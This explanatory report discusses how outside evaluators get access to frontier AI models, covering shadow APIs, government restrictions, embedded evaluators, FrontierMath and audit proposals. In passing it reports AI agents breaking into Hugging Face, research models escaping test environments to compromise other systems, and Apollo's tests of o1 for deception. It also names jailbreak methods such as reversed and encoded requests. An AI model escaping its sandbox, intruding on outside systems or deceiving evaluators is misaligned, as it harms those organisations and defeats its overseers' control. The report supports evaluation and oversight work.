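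Dependence on a provider can also bias a team's findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies and so risks capture, in which evaluators come to serve the industry's interests or share its outlook. It adds that testing on the companies' terms narrows the purpose of evaluation to what developers need. Without changing any scores, a benchmark team that wants its access renewed might drop a category that embarrasses the provider or choose a gentler headline.

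No one knows how often this happens. A multi-year agreement that gives the provider no veto would reduce the pressure. A team that avoids agreements and uses ordinary accounts still depends on the provider, with no promise of continued access. Harrington and Vermeulen describe researchers who lost several paid accounts without a refund after testing whether Midjourney's image generator would produce material that might infringe copyright.

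### Open-weight models and disclosed blocks

A team can avoid needing an agreement by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the team runs the model on its own machines, no provider can filter its prompts, close its account or change the version. Other researchers can download the same files and repeat the test.

Large models need expensive hardware, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that many companies run them cheaply for others. Two shared facilities, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the US and its European counterpart, let researchers study the internals of widely used open-weight models for free.

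Filters can return, however, when a team uses an open-weight model on somebody else's machines. *Code as a Weapon* used several models to label its prompts, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, accessed for free through OpenRouter. The service persistently refused 123 prompts, of which 115 came from a single collection of 520 openly harmful requests (about 22% of that collection). The paper concludes that the company hosting the model had added its own filter. A team that rents access to an open-weight model should therefore check for blocks just as it would with a closed one.

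A bigger limitation is that results from an open-weight model don't show how a closed one would behave. A team comparing Claude, GPT and Gemini has to test those models. Without an arrangement, the best it can do is use public access and disclose every block.

Eisner separated filtered requests from failed connections and invalid answers when testing models on the logic puzzles in EnigmaForge. The filters blocked 206 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5, 176 with Claude Opus 5 and 155 with Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 had 157 failed connections and no blocks. A script that recorded only "no answer" would have made Kimi K3 look as heavily filtered as Sonnet 5.

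Davidovich and colleagues also sorted their flagged trials by the message each provider returned. This takes minutes and lets readers tell which filters the team faced.

### Unofficial resellers

Some researchers can't get even an ordinary account, because the provider doesn't sell access in their country or charges more than they can pay. Many turn to unofficial resellers, which *Real Money, Fake Models* calls shadow APIs. A shadow API uses its own credentials to sell access to well-known models, gets around the provider's regional restrictions and doesn't document where it sends requests. OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure don't count, because they disclose their routes.

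To find out how common the practice is, the researchers first searched 2,113 papers that had public code and were accepted at two major conferences in 2024, ICLR and ACL. They found 92 projects that used a language model's API, of which 21 (about 23%) used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, collected any new addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. This process identified 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

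The 23% is the better guide to how common the practice is, because the 187 papers came from a deliberate search for users of these services. Both figures cover research on language models in general, so the share among safety benchmarks could be higher or lower. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access. The researchers worry that neither the authors nor their readers can tell which model produced the results, though they don't treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself.

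Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited three of the services. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service and compared the resulting 24 endpoints with the official APIs. One check, fingerprinting, sent a set of chosen questions and found the known model whose answers were most similar. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but differed from it by an unusual amount. When the researchers tried the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model 3% of the time, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 11 mismatches.

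Fingerprinting is better at detecting a problem than at identifying the substitute model. On two services, one of which charged the full official price, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But it scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a competition-level mathematics test. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse, so the substitute may have been a different model.

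A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check on all three services, yet it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the services had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. An endpoint's price had no clear relationship to its loss of accuracy.

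Models appeared safer through the shadow APIs in some tests and less safe in others. The researchers tried four jailbreak methods on 150 harmful requests from two existing benchmarks and scored the replies for harmfulness. With requests written backwards, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on one benchmark through the official API but only about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A team using one of those services would have reported that Gemini was considerably safer than it was. With encoded text, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one shadow API, both close to zero.

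A shadow API also rules out any arrangement with the provider. The provider sees only the reseller's account, so it can't recognise the university's prompts or apply a permission to them. If the provider closes that account, the researchers lose access in the middle of their study and have nobody to appeal to. Individuals who don't disclose a verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time the paper was finished.

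The safest alternative for a team in a restricted country is to have co-authors elsewhere send the prompts through the official API. If that isn't possible, *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends testing the service before the study and repeating short checks at least daily or every few thousand requests. The team should save the raw replies and publish the full web address, claimed model version, dates and price. If the service fails a check, the team shouldn't present its results as those of the advertised model.

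## Who gets to run institutional evaluations

A university team that can't get an arrangement with a provider can usually run its benchmark through an ordinary account. But if the provider uses a model only internally or gives it only to chosen partners, no one can benchmark it without the provider's consent. Since June 2026, the US government has also had a say in who gets some of the leading American models.

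Most outsiders who get testing access run institutional evaluations, which are recurring evaluations by a standing body such as a government institute, a nonprofit or an industry consortium.

### Models with no public route

Some of the behaviour evaluators most want to study happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model couldn't have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

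In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting the incidents but notes that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

Other models are finished but restricted. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.1, it made the model available only to a set of US organisations. The university team couldn't have added Mythos 5.1 to its benchmark by paying more or accepting blocks. Even if Anthropic had whitelisted the team, it would have had no public access to compare with its whitelisted access.

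### Voluntary agreements with two governments

The UK set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. Leading companies have voluntarily let it test models before release, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute has no legal power to make a company keep sharing its models.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

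Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which the university team would have to negotiate for. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, which matters if an attacker could learn something from the test itself. A university can't offer a company either. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, so a company has reasons to cooperate beyond the results of one evaluation.

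The agreements can change when the government changes. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement describes the agreements mainly as a way to inform the government and encourage voluntary product improvements, and it includes no commitment to publish the results. A government institute may therefore have excellent access but publish little of what it finds.

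### How the US government became a second gatekeeper

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

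The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, using a classified process to measure their cyber abilities. Academics therefore can't inspect one of the most consequential AI benchmarks in the US.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power, an export control directive that suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, so even an American university with a signed agreement would have lost access on the same day as everyone else.

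The government cited national security. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed the directive came from a research claim that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had identified only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic is right about the cause, a jailbreak finding contributed to the withdrawal of a model worldwide. That gives providers another reason to be nervous about outside testers, and testers another reason to report such findings privately first.

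Two days after the directive, 54 security professionals and vendors published an open letter asking the government to lift it. They accepted that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models had equivalent abilities and that the ban took useful tools away from defenders. They also asked for an open, scientific and transparent way to assess AI risks.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter dated 26 June, it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a small group, which Anthropic described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's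 advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic doesn't keep its commitments.

OpenAI went through a milder version of this. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). According to the report, the government now had to approve the partner lists for OpenAI's Daybreak and for Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had controlled access to its Mythos cybersecurity model. The White House called participation voluntary, but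 CNBC's sources disagreed.

Both descriptions could be partly right. The June order lets a company decline to take part, but a company that had just watched the government shut down two of Anthropic's models might not feel free to decline. Either way, a provider that wants to give an evaluation team access may have to ask someone else first.

### The interruption of UK testing

In September, the dispute reached UK AISI, from which Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

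In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that a senior US official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official explained that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

The US position has some merit. If a new model can find weaknesses in government networks, it makes sense to fix them before more people can use it. The June order had already put the US government ahead of other trusted partners. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so any existing policy evidently let Britain have some models eventually.

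But a long enough delay to a pre-release test has the same effect as a ban. All three September models were already on sale when Politico published its report, so anything UK AISI found afterwards would come too late to affect the decision to release them. Stan notes that Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so its money and expertise were not enough to protect its access.

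On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays that the reversal followed lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), also relied on the Telegraph. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters. The reversal is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the September request, which a British official had confirmed.

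Accounts also differ on whether the White House originally ordered companies to stop sharing models, as Butcher says, or requested it, as Stan, Kelly and Reuters say. A request would be easier to withdraw and to repeat than an order. Nothing in the reports of the reversal suggests that UK AISI gained a legal right to the next model.

### What METR and Apollo had to offer

METR and Apollo Research have no government backing, yet both have people working inside OpenAI, and METR also has people inside Anthropic. Both started early. METR, which began as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 for deceptive behaviour before its release in 2024. By 2026, each had several years of published work on AI companies' most capable models.

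They also each have enough staff to send six people into a company, whereas a university team may struggle to fund even part of one position for access work.

Security matters too, since an evaluator of an unreleased model becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal it. Working in the company's offices on its equipment solves much of this problem, but only for an evaluator that can move people there. Evaluators may also not be the only weak point. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, who said that AI companies couldn't prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models.

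Prior relationships with companies are harder to justify as a criterion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that evaluation was voluntary and at the companies' discretion, which limited access for evaluators without existing relationships with them. Earlier access also makes later access easier to get, because it is the main source of the expertise that Anthropic requires of evaluators.

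Bak-Coleman is harsher on the evaluators who get access, arguing that the members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who move between companies and evaluators. In his reading, the Forum's AEF-1 standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Those donors could lose money if one of those companies does badly in an evaluation.

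The usual defence of evaluators with ties to AI companies is that few people understand AI systems well enough to test them, and many who do have worked at an AI company. Excluding them all would leave evaluators less able to notice when a company was misleading them. It is also fairer to judge an evaluator by its decisions than by whom its staff know. METR disagreed with Anthropic over an early warning threshold, which counts in METR's favour. But outsiders can't judge decisions that an evaluator never publishes, so the defence is much stronger for donors and past jobs that the evaluator has disclosed.

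A new evaluator may be able to get its tests run sooner by working with an established one. The university team could offer its 1,000 prompts to METR or a government institute, which could run them on a restricted model. The team would give up control of the test and perhaps the right to publish every result, but it would get results it could not get through an ordinary account.

### MLCommons, a consortium that grades its members' models

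An industry consortium can negotiate on behalf of many researchers. MLCommons, a consortium best known for computer hardware benchmarks, announced a working group on AI safety in 2023. The group's participants included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with academics. Their work led to the AILuminate benchmark, which MLCommons released in December 2024.

AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate speech and self-harm, with more than 24,000 prompts. MLCommons sends prompts to a model and uses other models to judge whether each reply is a violation. It then grades the model on a five-level scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", mostly by comparing the model's share of violations with that of a reference system built from openly available models. MLCommons said at the launch that none of the models tested had been exposed to the prompts beforehand or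 had access to the judging models.

Like a university, MLCommons has to test closed models through the provider's API. But several providers already have staff in its working groups. Those staff know what the benchmark is for and can find the colleague who can lift a rate limit or answer a question about a filter. A provider and MLCommons can also use the same relationship for every later round.

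A provider can take part in a working group without agreeing to a particular test, and it's harder to find out what it consented to than whether it took part. Consent could mean letting MLCommons send prompts through the ordinary filters, giving it a whitelisted account, or approving the publication of a grade after seeing it. If a provider can withdraw its model after seeing a poor grade, the published list will make the market look safer than it is. MLCommons could clarify this by stating, for each system, how it got access, which filters were active, and whether the provider could have stopped publication.

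The consortium's structure also creates a conflict of interest. The companies help decide which hazards count and how bad a reply must be to count as a violation. MLCommons's president at the time of the launch worked at Google, which had models in the first results. One condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter is that AI companies shouldn't own or govern the organisations that embed evaluators with them. A consortium whose members include those companies would have trouble meeting that condition, although the letter is about embedded evaluators rather than public benchmarks.

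The companies' involvement also has benefits. Their staff know how people misuse the models, and a provider that helped to write a test is less likely to dismiss its results. No system in the first results was graded "Excellent", and OpenAI's GPT-4o got "Good", the middle grade. These grades count against the suspicion that members simply award themselves top marks, but they don't prove independence, since the companies could have influenced the scale itself.

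A team could write its own prompts for AILuminate's hazard categories and run them from an ordinary account. If its ranking of the models differed sharply from the official one, the team would have good reason to ask MLCommons about the test conditions.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the clearest case of a provider's funding causing trouble for an evaluator, although it tests very difficult mathematics rather than safety. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

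It emerged in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 held-out problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3.

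Critics objected that OpenAI had announced a record score on a test whose answers it held. Even without training on the problems, the company could have used them to choose between versions of a model or to see which kinds of mathematics needed more work. The secrecy also kept contributors from deciding whether to write problems for OpenAI, and some might have declined.

Epoch AI said in its defence that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the material and had supported the idea of a held-out set. Expert mathematicians are expensive, and without OpenAI's money the benchmark might have been much smaller or not existed. Epoch AI's fee also didn't depend on how well o3 did.

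A held-out set is a good safeguard, but 50 problems can reveal only large distortions. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions the company has and 25% of the 50 whose solutions it hasn't. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two rates is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.13

That is 13 percentage points either way. A company could gain five or ten points from seeing the solutions, and the comparison would often not detect the gain. The university team would have the same problem if it showed a provider most of its prompts and withheld only a few.

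In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 itself and got about 10%. The result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, though it looked bad for the company. OpenAI had probably used more computing power in December, the released o3 wasn't the same model, and the set of problems had changed. The gap supports having the evaluator run the test and name the exact version more than it supports any claim about leaked answers.

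The Evaluator Forum's letter says that embedded evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, do no other significant business with AI companies and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. The disclosure rule would have prevented the secrecy, but the payment rule wouldn't have applied, because a company can pay a fixed fee and still receive the benchmark's answers. A benchmark's funding agreement therefore needs a separate clause on who can see the test set.

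### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

FrontierMath raised the question of what an evaluator may share with a company. In October 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of researchers who had allegedly shared information with METR raised the question of what a company's researchers may share with an evaluator.

A company has a reasonable case for enforcing its rules here. It gives an evaluator sensitive material because it expects that material to go through agreed channels. If employees decide for themselves what to pass on, they may reveal security weaknesses, personal information or methods that competitors would copy, and the company may respond by giving evaluators less. Employees also can't always tell what an evaluator's contract already covers.

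The argument for the researchers is that agreed channels let the company choose what the evaluator hears. An employee may be the only person who knows that a test was badly run or that a monitor was switched off. If people can lose their jobs for passing this on, the evaluator will hear mostly from those with nothing awkward to report. Other employees may become more careful about what they tell METR even if they don't know exactly what happened in October.

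Which case is stronger depends on what the researchers shared, whether METR was already entitled to see it, and whether the researchers had first raised it inside the company, none of which the allegation alone establishes. A company could reduce the conflict by letting any employee take a safety concern to the evaluator, provided that neither publishes it without the agreed review. Apollo's November terms with OpenAI don't go that far.

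### Letting an independent body decide

If companies and governments both have interests in who gets access, an independent body could choose the evaluators instead, as Longpre and colleagues suggested. It could also check each applicant's identity once for all providers, which would save much of the time that six separate applications take.

NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, lists three main risks of wider access to models. Researchers may face copyright or breach-of-contract claims, companies may lose trade secrets or have their security weakened, and people whose data appears in an evaluation may lose their privacy. NTIA notes that an API can reduce the security risk because the researcher never holds the model.

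Independent approval is fairly easy to defend for the university team's 1,000 prompts, but harder to defend for a restricted model with strong hacking abilities, where the provider and the public would suffer the damage from a mistaken approval. A sensible version would let the independent body decide on access to released models and let the provider object, on stated security grounds, to access to any other model. Neither approach would have helped in June, because the body's approval couldn't have overridden an export directive.

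### Audit standards and a conditional safe harbour

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating outside evaluation more like financial auditing. Auditors would have access to confidential material to verify companies' claims about safety and security. They would look at the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and its decision-making, not just test a product.

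The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the second, which is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

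The proposal deals directly with several of the problems above.

| Problem | What Brundage and colleagues propose | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A company picks a friendly evaluator | Standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for auditors | The company may still choose among accredited auditors |
| Staff move between companies and evaluators | Waiting periods in both directions | Fewer experts may be willing to become auditors |
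| Evaluators depend on the companies' money | Disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on other ways to pay | Nobody has yet shown which payment model would work |
| Poor evaluators produce reassuring reports | Accreditation, and an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke it | Small teams may not be able to afford accreditation |
| A result goes out of date | Findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold | A company may be slow to reveal a change |

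The "auditor of auditors" is modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Enron's auditor had extensive access to the company's books and also earned large consulting fees from the company. The comparison supports the call for oversight, but it is also a warning, because financial auditing was a long-established profession when it failed at Enron.

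Brundage and colleagues want the safe harbour to protect good-faith research and auditing only if the auditor follows established best practices. A careless auditor would remain liable for damage. This answers part of the objection that safe harbours shelter bad actors. It may also favour large organisations, because a student team can't easily prove that it meets a professional standard written for firms, even though it can obey disclosure rules.

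Staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper. These organisations could become accredited auditors under the scheme, and Brundage's own organisation, AVERI, promotes such audits. Their experience makes the paper better informed, but the proposal probably also favours specialist auditors over newcomers. Newcomers could still take part, because the paper suggests that auditors use subcontractors and consortia when they lack expertise. A university with a good benchmark could supply the benchmarking part of an audit.

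For now, the companies' commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks one risks little besides its reputation. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

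### Government evaluators in pending US bills

Congress could make access compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

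Under CAISI's and UK AISI's arrangements, a company can stop cooperating. A legal duty to cooperate would fix this weakness. It would also let evaluators publish criticism without worrying, at least, that the company won't invite them back.

They might have to worry about the government instead. The Commerce Department, which would house the new regulator, suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and later restored them in return for commitments from Anthropic. The security professionals who criticised that decision objected partly to how the government made it. A law could address that objection by requiring the government to publish its reasons and allow an appeal. Brundage and colleagues raise a separate concern that governments may lack the expertise, capacity and speed to do all of this work themselves.

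The SAFE AI Act would also be slow, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start. As Transformer describes them, the bills cover the government's own access. They might produce better tests of unreleased models, but a university wanting to run its benchmark would probably still have to ask the provider.

### When access doesn't produce evidence

These remedies all aim to give more evaluators access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful once companies have committed to providing that access. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

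Two scales with similar names illustrate the distinction in the Brookings title. The access levels from Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator can see, while the assurance levels from Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence a reader should have in the conclusion. An evaluation with full access to a model's internals would have a high access level, but its assurance level would still be low if the evaluator asked a vague question, tested the wrong version, or let the company choose the examples.

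For a narrow question, such as how often a public model gives unsafe replies to the university team's 1,000 prompts, the team can produce strong evidence from an ordinary account if it records the exact model version, every block and the scoring rule. An embedded evaluator may see far more, but gives readers less to check if they report only that a company's safeguards seem adequate.

Better access helps when it removes a specific uncertainty, as the replies to the blocked prompts did in the earlier example. A team that asks for access should be able to name that uncertainty and say which result would change its conclusion. It can also publish its questions and scoring rules before it sees any confidential material, so that readers can still tell whether it answered the questions if material is later redacted.
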